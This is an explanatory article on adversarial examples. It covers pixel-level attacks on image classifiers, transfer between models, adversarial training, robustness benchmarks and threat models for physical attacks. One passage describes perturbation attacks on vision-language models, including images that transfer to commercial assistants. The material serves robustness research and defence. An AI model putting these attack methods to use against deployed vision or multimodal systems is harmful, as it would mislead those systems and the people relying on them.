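# Do adversarial perturbations carry over from image classifiers to physical objects and structured inputs?

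## Image classifiers and the vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, without changing the right answer. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that pixel changes too small to see could make an image classifier give almost any answer.

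In many experiments on image classifiers, the attacker edits the numbers that go into the model. Many real attackers could not do that. Someone who wants to confuse a car's camera can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot edit the image inside the car. Many other models don't take images and instead work from data such as a bank transaction, the speeds of a robot's joints or the position of the pieces on a board. Experiments are needed to find out whether the attacks still work in these settings, and the relevant ones use terms that were developed for images.

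### An image as a list of numbers

A grey digital image is a grid of pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). Writing the grids out row after row turns the picture into one long list of numbers, called a vector. The small images of handwritten digits in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues have 784 numbers each. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) resize photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which with three colours comes to 150,528 numbers. Researchers commonly divide every number by 255 so that they all lie between 0 and 1, which makes one step of brightness 1/255, or about 0.004.

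An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class it can name. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks that paint a few thin rectangles over a picture, writes the function as f: ℝ^(H×W×3) → ℝ^C, which means that it turns height times width times three numbers into C scores. C is 1,000 for the version of the ImageNet photograph collection used in the paper. The scores also depend on the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers (often many millions) that training has set, usually written together as θ.

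Raw scores can be any numbers, so a last step called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only the classes "cat", "dog" and "fox", and gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e to each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, here "cat".

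### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong an output is, given the correct label. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. If it shows a fox, the loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.41.

Training and attacking both work on this number, from opposite ends. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, present the two as a pair of optimisation problems:

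- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: choose δ from a permitted set Δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation, which lists the amount to add to each number in the image. An attack changes the image to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images.

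To raise the loss efficiently, an attacker needs to know which pixel values affect it most and whether to increase or decrease each one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input provides this information. It has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Suppose an image has three grey pixels and the gradient is (3, −1, 0.2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Brightening the second by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.01, so an attacker would darken it instead. Changing the third has little effect. These figures hold only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does.

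An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient efficiently with backpropagation, the procedure that also finds the gradient for training. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 entries. Without the parameters, an attacker would have to estimate the entries by changing the image a little and watching the output.

### Measuring the size of a change

With no limit on δ, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a fox, and the output "fox" would be correct. The permitted set Δ must therefore exclude changes that alter the correct label, and researchers usually try to do this by capping the size of δ. The cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

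A norm is a rule that assigns a single size to a list of changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes three widely used norms. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is how many numbers changed.

Suppose a three-pixel image goes from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90). The changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The largest of them, ignoring the sign, is 0.04, so that is the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Other changes to the same image rank differently under the two rules:

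| Change to the three pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| (+0.04, +0.04, +0.04) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 3 |
| (0, −0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

An L∞ limit of 0.04 allows the first two changes, and an L2 limit of 0.06 allows only the first. The third change, which alters one pixel a great deal, is like a small-scale version of a sticker. It exceeds both limits even though it alters fewer pixels than the others.

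A value of ε therefore means little without its norm and scale. Wang and colleagues allow an L∞ change of 16/255, or sixteen steps of brightness. A perturbation that uses the whole allowance on every number has an L2 norm of about 24 for an image of 150,528 numbers, but only 0.11 for an image of three. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their distortion figures do not grow with image size and are not comparable with plain L2 distances.

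None of these norms measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values by a lot, but the photograph looks the same. Mądry and colleagues therefore treat the choice of Δ as specific to each domain and list small rotations and shifts as perturbations that the norms fail to capture.

### What the attacker wants and can see

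An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Gupta and colleagues write x̂ for the altered image and y for the answer before the attack. An untargeted attack succeeds when the top-scoring class of x̂ differs from y, and a targeted attack succeeds when it equals a chosen class t. With 1,000 classes, 999 outcomes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

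Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters and compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can do neither. Definitions vary slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Wang and colleagues name the use of the gradient as a key criterion, and this is the most useful distinction for following the experiments.

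A black-box attacker has roughly three ways to proceed:

- In a score-based attack, the model returns its probabilities. The attacker submits an altered image, checks whether the probability of the original answer fell, keeps the alteration if it did, and tries again. Gupta and colleagues work this way: their program tries 25 random rectangles, keeps the best, adds more, and later replaces old rectangles with better ones, for at most 5,000 or 10,000 rounds.
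- In a decision-based attack, the model returns only its final label, and the attacker feels along the boundary where one label gives way to another.
- In a transfer-based attack, the attacker may never query the target at all. He takes a different model to which he has white-box access (the surrogate), makes adversarial examples against that, and submits them to the target (the victim).

Papers usually summarize these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted, but they define that error differently. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the model's answer differs from the true label, while Gupta and colleagues count one when it differs from the same model's answer on the unaltered image. If a model mislabels 8 of 100 unaltered images, an attack that changes nothing scores 8% by the first definition and 0% by the second. Evaluators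 can remove this discrepancy by discarding those 8 images at the start, as Gupta and colleagues do for ImageNet, where they keep 500 photographs that the model classifies correctly. A success rate also depends on ε and on the number of queries the attacker may make, so two rates are comparable only when these match.

### Detectors and policies

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, which is of limited use to a car that must find two pedestrians, a van and a stop sign in the same scene. An object detector returns a list of the objects it finds. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write each entry as a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. A detector can therefore make more kinds of error than a classifier. It can miss an object, mislabel it, put the box in the wrong place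 or report an object that is not there.

Attacking a detector is also harder in one respect, as NIST points out, because the attacker must defeat the classification in several boxes of different scales rather than a single answer. A plain success rate does not suit a detector well. Zhu and colleagues instead report the fall in mean average precision, a standard score that is high when the detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms.

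A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to pick an action at each step. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of the world, from the observation, which is the description the agent receives and may be partial. An observation can be the pixel values from a camera or a list of joint angles and velocities. When the agent chooses among a fixed set of actions, its policy is built like a classifier, with one score per action and a softmax at the end.

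Unlike a classifier's answer, an agent's action changes the world and so affects the next input. The agent's goal is to maximize total reward over the whole run, and often no single action is correct, so "error" needs another meaning, such as a drop in total reward. A bad action may not lower that total if the next action corrects it, but it may also end the run.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

The literature uses "transfer" in both a strict sense and broader ones. In the strict sense, used by Wang and colleagues, an adversarial example made against one model transfers if it also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had called this "cross model generalization". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, extends the term to attacks that pass from one task to another, such as from classification to detection. Gupta and colleagues have one appendix on "Cross-Model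 Transferability" and another on "Physical Transfer", in which they photograph altered images with a phone. Zhu and colleagues refer to both "cross-model" and "digital-to-physical" transferability in one paragraph.

From here on, "transfer" means only that an attack designed for one model also works on another. An attack "carries over" if it works in one setting, such as pixels, and also in another, such as physical objects or database records. An attack can do either without the other. A printed sticker might fool the model it was designed for, through a real camera, but fail against every other model, while an altered image file might fool ten models but stop working once printed. Some experiments test both at once, which makes a failure hard to interpret. If a printed pattern doesn't fool an unfamiliar detector, the cause could be either the printing or the change of model.

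### The question in two parts

A pixel attack may not work on a physical object, because the attacker can no longer set every number of x + δ directly. He controls only a pattern, and the camera produces the numbers. Zhu and colleagues write the resulting image as A(x, p, τ), where x is the scene, p is the pattern, and τ is the scale, rotation, viewpoint and lighting under which the camera captures it. The attacker must choose p before he knows τ, and for a moving car τ is different in every frame.

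The other part is whether the attack still works when the system does not read pixels. The definitions of the loss, the gradient and the norms do not depend on pixels, so in principle an attacker can compute a gradient for a list of joint velocities as readily as for a photograph. But images are convenient to attack in ways that other inputs may not be. NIST notes that their values are continuous, which lets gradient methods work on them directly. Images also contain a very large number of values, and almost any small change to those values gives another valid picture of the same thing. A loan application might have twenty entries, some of which must be whole numbers and some of which are calculated from the others. In chess, the smallest possible change, moving one pawn by one square, can turn a won position into a lost one. A program that then changes its evaluation is right to do so, which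 means the altered position is not an adversarial example.

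## How small pixel changes fool an image classifier

In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues asked how little of a picture they would have to change before a network put it in a class of their choosing. For an image x with m numbers, a classifier f and a target class l, they looked for the change r that solves this problem:

- Minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 norm of the change.
- Keep f(x + r) = l, so that the classifier answers l.
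- Keep x + r in [0, 1]^m, so that every number is still a valid pixel value.

The requirement that the network answer l is hard to optimise directly, because the label stays the same as the pixels change and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The method instead minimises a smooth substitute, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low when the network answers l. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its label; if c is too small, the label changes but the image is altered more than necessary. The method searches for the value of c at which the label only just changes, running box-constrained L-BFGS at each value it tries. This standard optimiser follows the gradient, uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. It finds a small change to the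 image, but not necessarily the smallest.

The search succeeded on every image they tried. They ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on AlexNet, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs, and on a network trained on about ten million images from YouTube. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or about 1.7 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. AlexNet classified every altered photograph they printed as "ostrich".

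Digits needed larger changes, with an average distortion between 0.058 and 0.14 depending on the network. Random noise has to be far stronger to do comparable damage. The classifier got none of the adversarial examples right at a distortion of about 0.06, but it still got 51% of the digits right under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which makes them hardly readable.

### Examples that fool more than one network

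Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered digits on networks other than the one they had attacked. The table shows some of the results. FC100-100-10 is a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs, and FC200-200-10 has 200 units in each hidden layer. FC10(1) is a linear classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights.

| Images shown | Average distortion | Error of FC100-100-10 | Error of FC200-200-10 | Error of FC10(1) |
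|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for FC100-100-10 | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Made for FC200-200-10 | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 23.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 22.7% |

Examples made for the larger network gave the smaller one an error of 20.3%, while random noise about 50% stronger gave it 0%. Both networks classify all the unaltered training images correctly, so the alterations account for the whole 20.3%. The 21.1% and 23.8% in the last column are weaker evidence of transfer, because FC10(1) misclassifies 21.2% of the training images even when they are unaltered. Transfer was also weaker in the other direction, with only 6.6% of the examples made for the smaller network fooling the larger one.

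To test whether the networks shared a weakness because they had learned from the same digits, the researchers split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Examples made to fool the first network gave the second an error of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The direction of a perturbation therefore transfers quite well, but a perturbation just large enough to fool one network is often too small to fool another.

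### Faster attacks

The L-BFGS search is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it at more than 50 seconds per image for one small colour-image network on a laptop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

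The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1. For the three-pixel gradient (3, −1, 0.2) from the previous section and an ε of 0.01, the change is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.042. The third pixel contributes little to that rise, but an L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change it without having to change the others less.

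On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this one step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 changes each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels, which is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Photographs need much smaller changes. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* shows a picture that the network VGG-19 labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. An FGSM change of at most 4/255 per pixel value makes the network give it another label.

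A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which goes out of date as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient again at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a typical recent setting, with 100 steps of 1/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

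The loss has many separate peaks within the range of allowed perturbations, so PGD could easily have stopped at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

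FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss as far as they can. DeepFool goes back to the original question of how near the closest wrong answer is. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the answer is exact:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

If w is (3, 4) and the score is 1, then r is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2 and brings the score to zero. For a neural network, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, the changes it found averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it minimises the L2 norm and FGSM was designed for L∞. Still, measuring this network's robustness with FGSM alone would have overestimated it many times over.

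### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new change for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change v that works on most pictures. The norm of v had to stay under a limit, and adding v had to change the classifier's label for at least a chosen share of pictures.

The procedure starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the classifier already gives x + v a different label from image x, the procedure moves on to the next image. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v over the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back inside the size limit. It repeats the whole pass until v fools the classifier on enough of the set.

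Patterns built from 10,000 training images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network, while altering each pixel value by at most 10 steps of brightness out of 255 (an L∞ limit). A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. These rates include changes from a wrong label to the right one, so they slightly overstate the errors.

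The patterns also transfer to other networks. The one built for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on five other networks, while the one built for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46% on other networks. An attacker can use such a pattern without knowing the target network's parameters or seeing the image in advance, which matters when the image will come from a camera.

### Why tiny changes add up

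A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can greatly change an output. Its score is w·x, the sum of every input multiplied by its weight, so adding a change η to the image adds w·η to the score. If no input can change by more than ε (an L∞ limit), the score increases most when every input with a positive weight is raised by ε and every input with a negative weight is lowered by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that for n inputs with an average weight size of m, the score then rises by εmn.

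An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of size 0.1, changing one pixel by ε = 0.05 moves the score by only 0.005. Changing every pixel by that amount in the direction that raises the score raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92. If the sign of each change is random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784, or about 0.14, which is 28 times less. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

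Suppose this classifier chooses between two classes and a score of 2 means 88% confidence in the right one. The aligned change lowers the score to −1.92 and the confidence to 13%, while the random change leaves the confidence close to 88%. Goodfellow and colleagues found similar fragility in a real linear classifier trained to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

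Deep networks show the same contrast between aligned and random changes. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) moved every pixel value of 200 ImageNet photographs up or down by 0.02. Choosing up or down at random did not affect the decisions of four test networks, which got 81.8% of the photographs right. Using directions computed from 270 other networks cut their accuracy to 13.2%.

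### Explanations and their evidence

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear classifiers. Engineers build networks from almost linear parts because this makes them easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, many tiny changes add up in the way just described. The success of FGSM supports this view, since the method treats the network as linear over the whole step.

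*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of images into regions and follow a different linear rule in each. If the explanation were literally correct, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. This rules out the strict version of the argument, but a looser version remains possible because FGSM needs only that the slope keep roughly the same direction from one region to the next. Neither version explains why separately trained networks should have similar slopes, though Goodfellow and colleagues hoped linearity would explain that too.

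Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and so helps predict the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A furry texture and a faint pattern that no person notices could both be useful features. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both. An attacker can then reverse the faint pattern without changing anything a person would notice.

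The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each training image was perturbed until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog, changed imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a cat, was labelled "cat", so to a person the labels looked wrong throughout. A new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on normal, correctly labelled photographs, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the new classes that also holds for normal photographs.

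When the new label is random, a perturbation could add a trace of the new class's visible features, and a network could learn from that trace. A second version of the experiment guards against this by always giving images of one class the same wrong label, such as labeling all dogs as cats. The visible features then consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the test, but the trained network scored 43.7%.

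This account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will find similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The feature account covers only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the faint patterns are, arguing that a model should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from truly useful features alone.

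Others question whether the patterns are really meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many correspond to small parts of features people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged 2,700 perturbations of the same photograph, made with 270 networks. A single perturbation looks like noise, but the average showed the outline of the object. People who saw only these averages picked the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. Averaging keeps what the networks share and removes what is specific to each, so this is good evidence about the part of a perturbation that transfers between networks, but weaker evidence about the rest.

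Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, which they sampled by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy, the set for a class such as "cat" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while natural photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to any dog image is enough to make the network classify it as "cat". Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions were more robust.

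The high dimension may describe the classifier's vulnerability more than explain it, because the measurement is not fully independent of that vulnerability. If a small change is enough to make the classifier label any noise image a "cat", samples that start from noise will stay spread out like noise, and their measured dimension will be high.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The linear argument is about how small changes add up, and the feature argument is about which directions matter and why different networks share them. The feature argument is more useful for understanding transfer.

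### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train a network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express this by nesting the attack problem inside the training problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, the program attacks the current network to find a damaging δ for each image in the batch. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels. The attack starts over at the next step because the network has changed.

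Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training in 2014, giving equal weight to ordinary images and FGSM images. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected from the linear example.

A network trained to resist FGSM can still fail against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM with a budget of 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network had learned to resist only FGSM's single step. The same training with a budget of 4/255 gave 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack.

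Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent (PGD). Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. They found that these networks had to be considerably larger than networks for ordinary classification.

These figures measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. They are upper limits, because a better attack may find a change that the first one missed. In the 2025 experiments, one network scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so PGD is not always as close to the worst case as the early results suggested.

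### How robust the best models are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
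|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, results have improved from 46% to 75% since 2017. But the defended networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the category, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

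A perfect score may be out of reach at these budgets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which CIFAR-10 robustness grew with the size of the network and its training set but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too and so no longer counted as adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because the success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 79.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy for Swin-L, a leading ImageNet network, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. AutoAttack therefore lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, a success rate of about 22%. For an undefended network, the rate is close to 100%.

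The same researchers tested whether robust networks divide images into categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people about half the time, largely because of the design, since exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given person on each image. Results from 17 other robust networks are better evidence because those networks played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' boundaries between categories therefore still differ from people's, even though the networks resist small changes.

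Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have the same weakness. Most contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into vectors for the rest of the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients through this encoder alone. It uses much less memory and time than an attack on the whole model, and it still worked against several models. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions, is also vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images it matches strongly to a phrase vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and that the figure was about the same for a string of random letters as for a meaningful phrase.

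How well attacks transfer between these models depends heavily on which two models are paired. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) made adversarial images with one version of CLIP and tested whether other models still ranked the right caption first. The attack succeeded in 83.52% of cases against another version of CLIP but in only 32.01% against ALBEF, which has a different design.

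Perturbations made on open models also affect commercial models that the attacker can only query. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that the altered images moved GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's answers away from the correct meaning. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

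Success is also harder to define here than for a classifier, because a caption has no single correct wording. *Grounding-Driven Attack* and *XSPA* (2026) both use another AI model to judge whether an answer has become wrong. Their success rates therefore depend on the judge as well as the attack, and cannot be compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench.

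## What the pixel attack assumes about the attacker

The attacks in the previous section fool almost any undefended image classifier, but only under particular conditions. The usual experiment makes six assumptions about the attacker:

- He can write to the pixel array after the camera has captured the image.
- He can set each pixel value independently of the others.
- He starts from a fixed image that he did not choose.
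- He must keep the change within a small norm.
- He knows the model's parameters or has a close substitute for the model.
- He wins as soon as the model gives one wrong output.

The fixed image and the small norm restrict the attacker, often more than real conditions would. The other four assumptions help the attacker. The experiment can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on the real attacker.

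### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

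Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim that a model is robust without a threat model. Suppose a developer says only that a classifier "resists adversarial examples". A critic can always fool it with a large enough change, and the developer can always reply that such a change doesn't count. If the developer instead claims the classifier withstands every change of L2 norm up to 1.5, one misclassified image within that limit refutes the claim. An image that fools the classifier under a different norm shows that the defence has limited use, but does not refute the claim.

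*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "evasion" for attacks that give a deployed model adversarial examples. It lists six attacker capabilities. A pixel attack needs "testing data control", the ability to alter what a deployed model receives. An attacker who cannot see the model's parameters may also need "query access", the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The remaining capabilities, such as control of the training data or the source code, mainly serve other kinds of attack.

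### Writing to the pixels

The first assumption is that the attacker can set every pixel value in the image. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers often leave this unstated. It holds when the attacker uploads an image file, but not when the image comes from somebody else's camera.

The pixel attack assumes that the attacker can set each pixel independently, which lets him make many tiny changes add up. Suppose the linear classifier from the previous section, with 784 pixels and weights of size 0.1, has half its weights positive and half negative. An attacker who chooses a direction for each pixel can move the score by 3.92 with changes of 0.05. If he can only brighten the whole image by 0.05, the positive and negative contributions cancel and the score does not change. Most physical attackers fall between these cases. A sticker lets them control some pixels, but the lighting and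 the camera affect all the pixels together.

### The fixed image and the invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules: the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm. They asked which real attackers face such limits, and sorted the possibilities into five groups:

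- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image, and nobody may be able to tell that he changed it.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** he receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing.
- **Non-suspicious input:** he may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** he may submit anything that delivers his content, such as an advertisement or a working piece of malware.
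- **Unconstrained input:** he may submit anything.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looks for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and finds no convincing case. In one scenario, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade software that recognises the original broadcast. His viewers need to be able to follow the fight, but they want the stream to succeed and will tolerate cropping, wide borders or a recording of a television screen, all of which pirates already use. In another, a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. He can hold up anything he can make, because nobody is watching.

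Gilmer and colleagues also discuss the most common example in the literature, a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. Either method works from every angle and in any light, and neither takes any knowledge of machine learning. A subtle change may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny, but the attacker doesn't need one to make cars miss the sign.

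An attacker who may choose his starting image might not need a perturbation at all. He can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Against a classifier with a 5% error rate, he has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in twenty random images. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this easier. By the accuracy figures in the previous section, the most robust model misclassifies random CIFAR-10 images about thirteen times as often as the best ordinary model.

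Robustness to small changes does not protect a model against large ones either. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defence, then the strongest known for that dataset, by changing background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit readable. The network misclassified every altered image. They also drew a single line across each image at a random angle, which takes no knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

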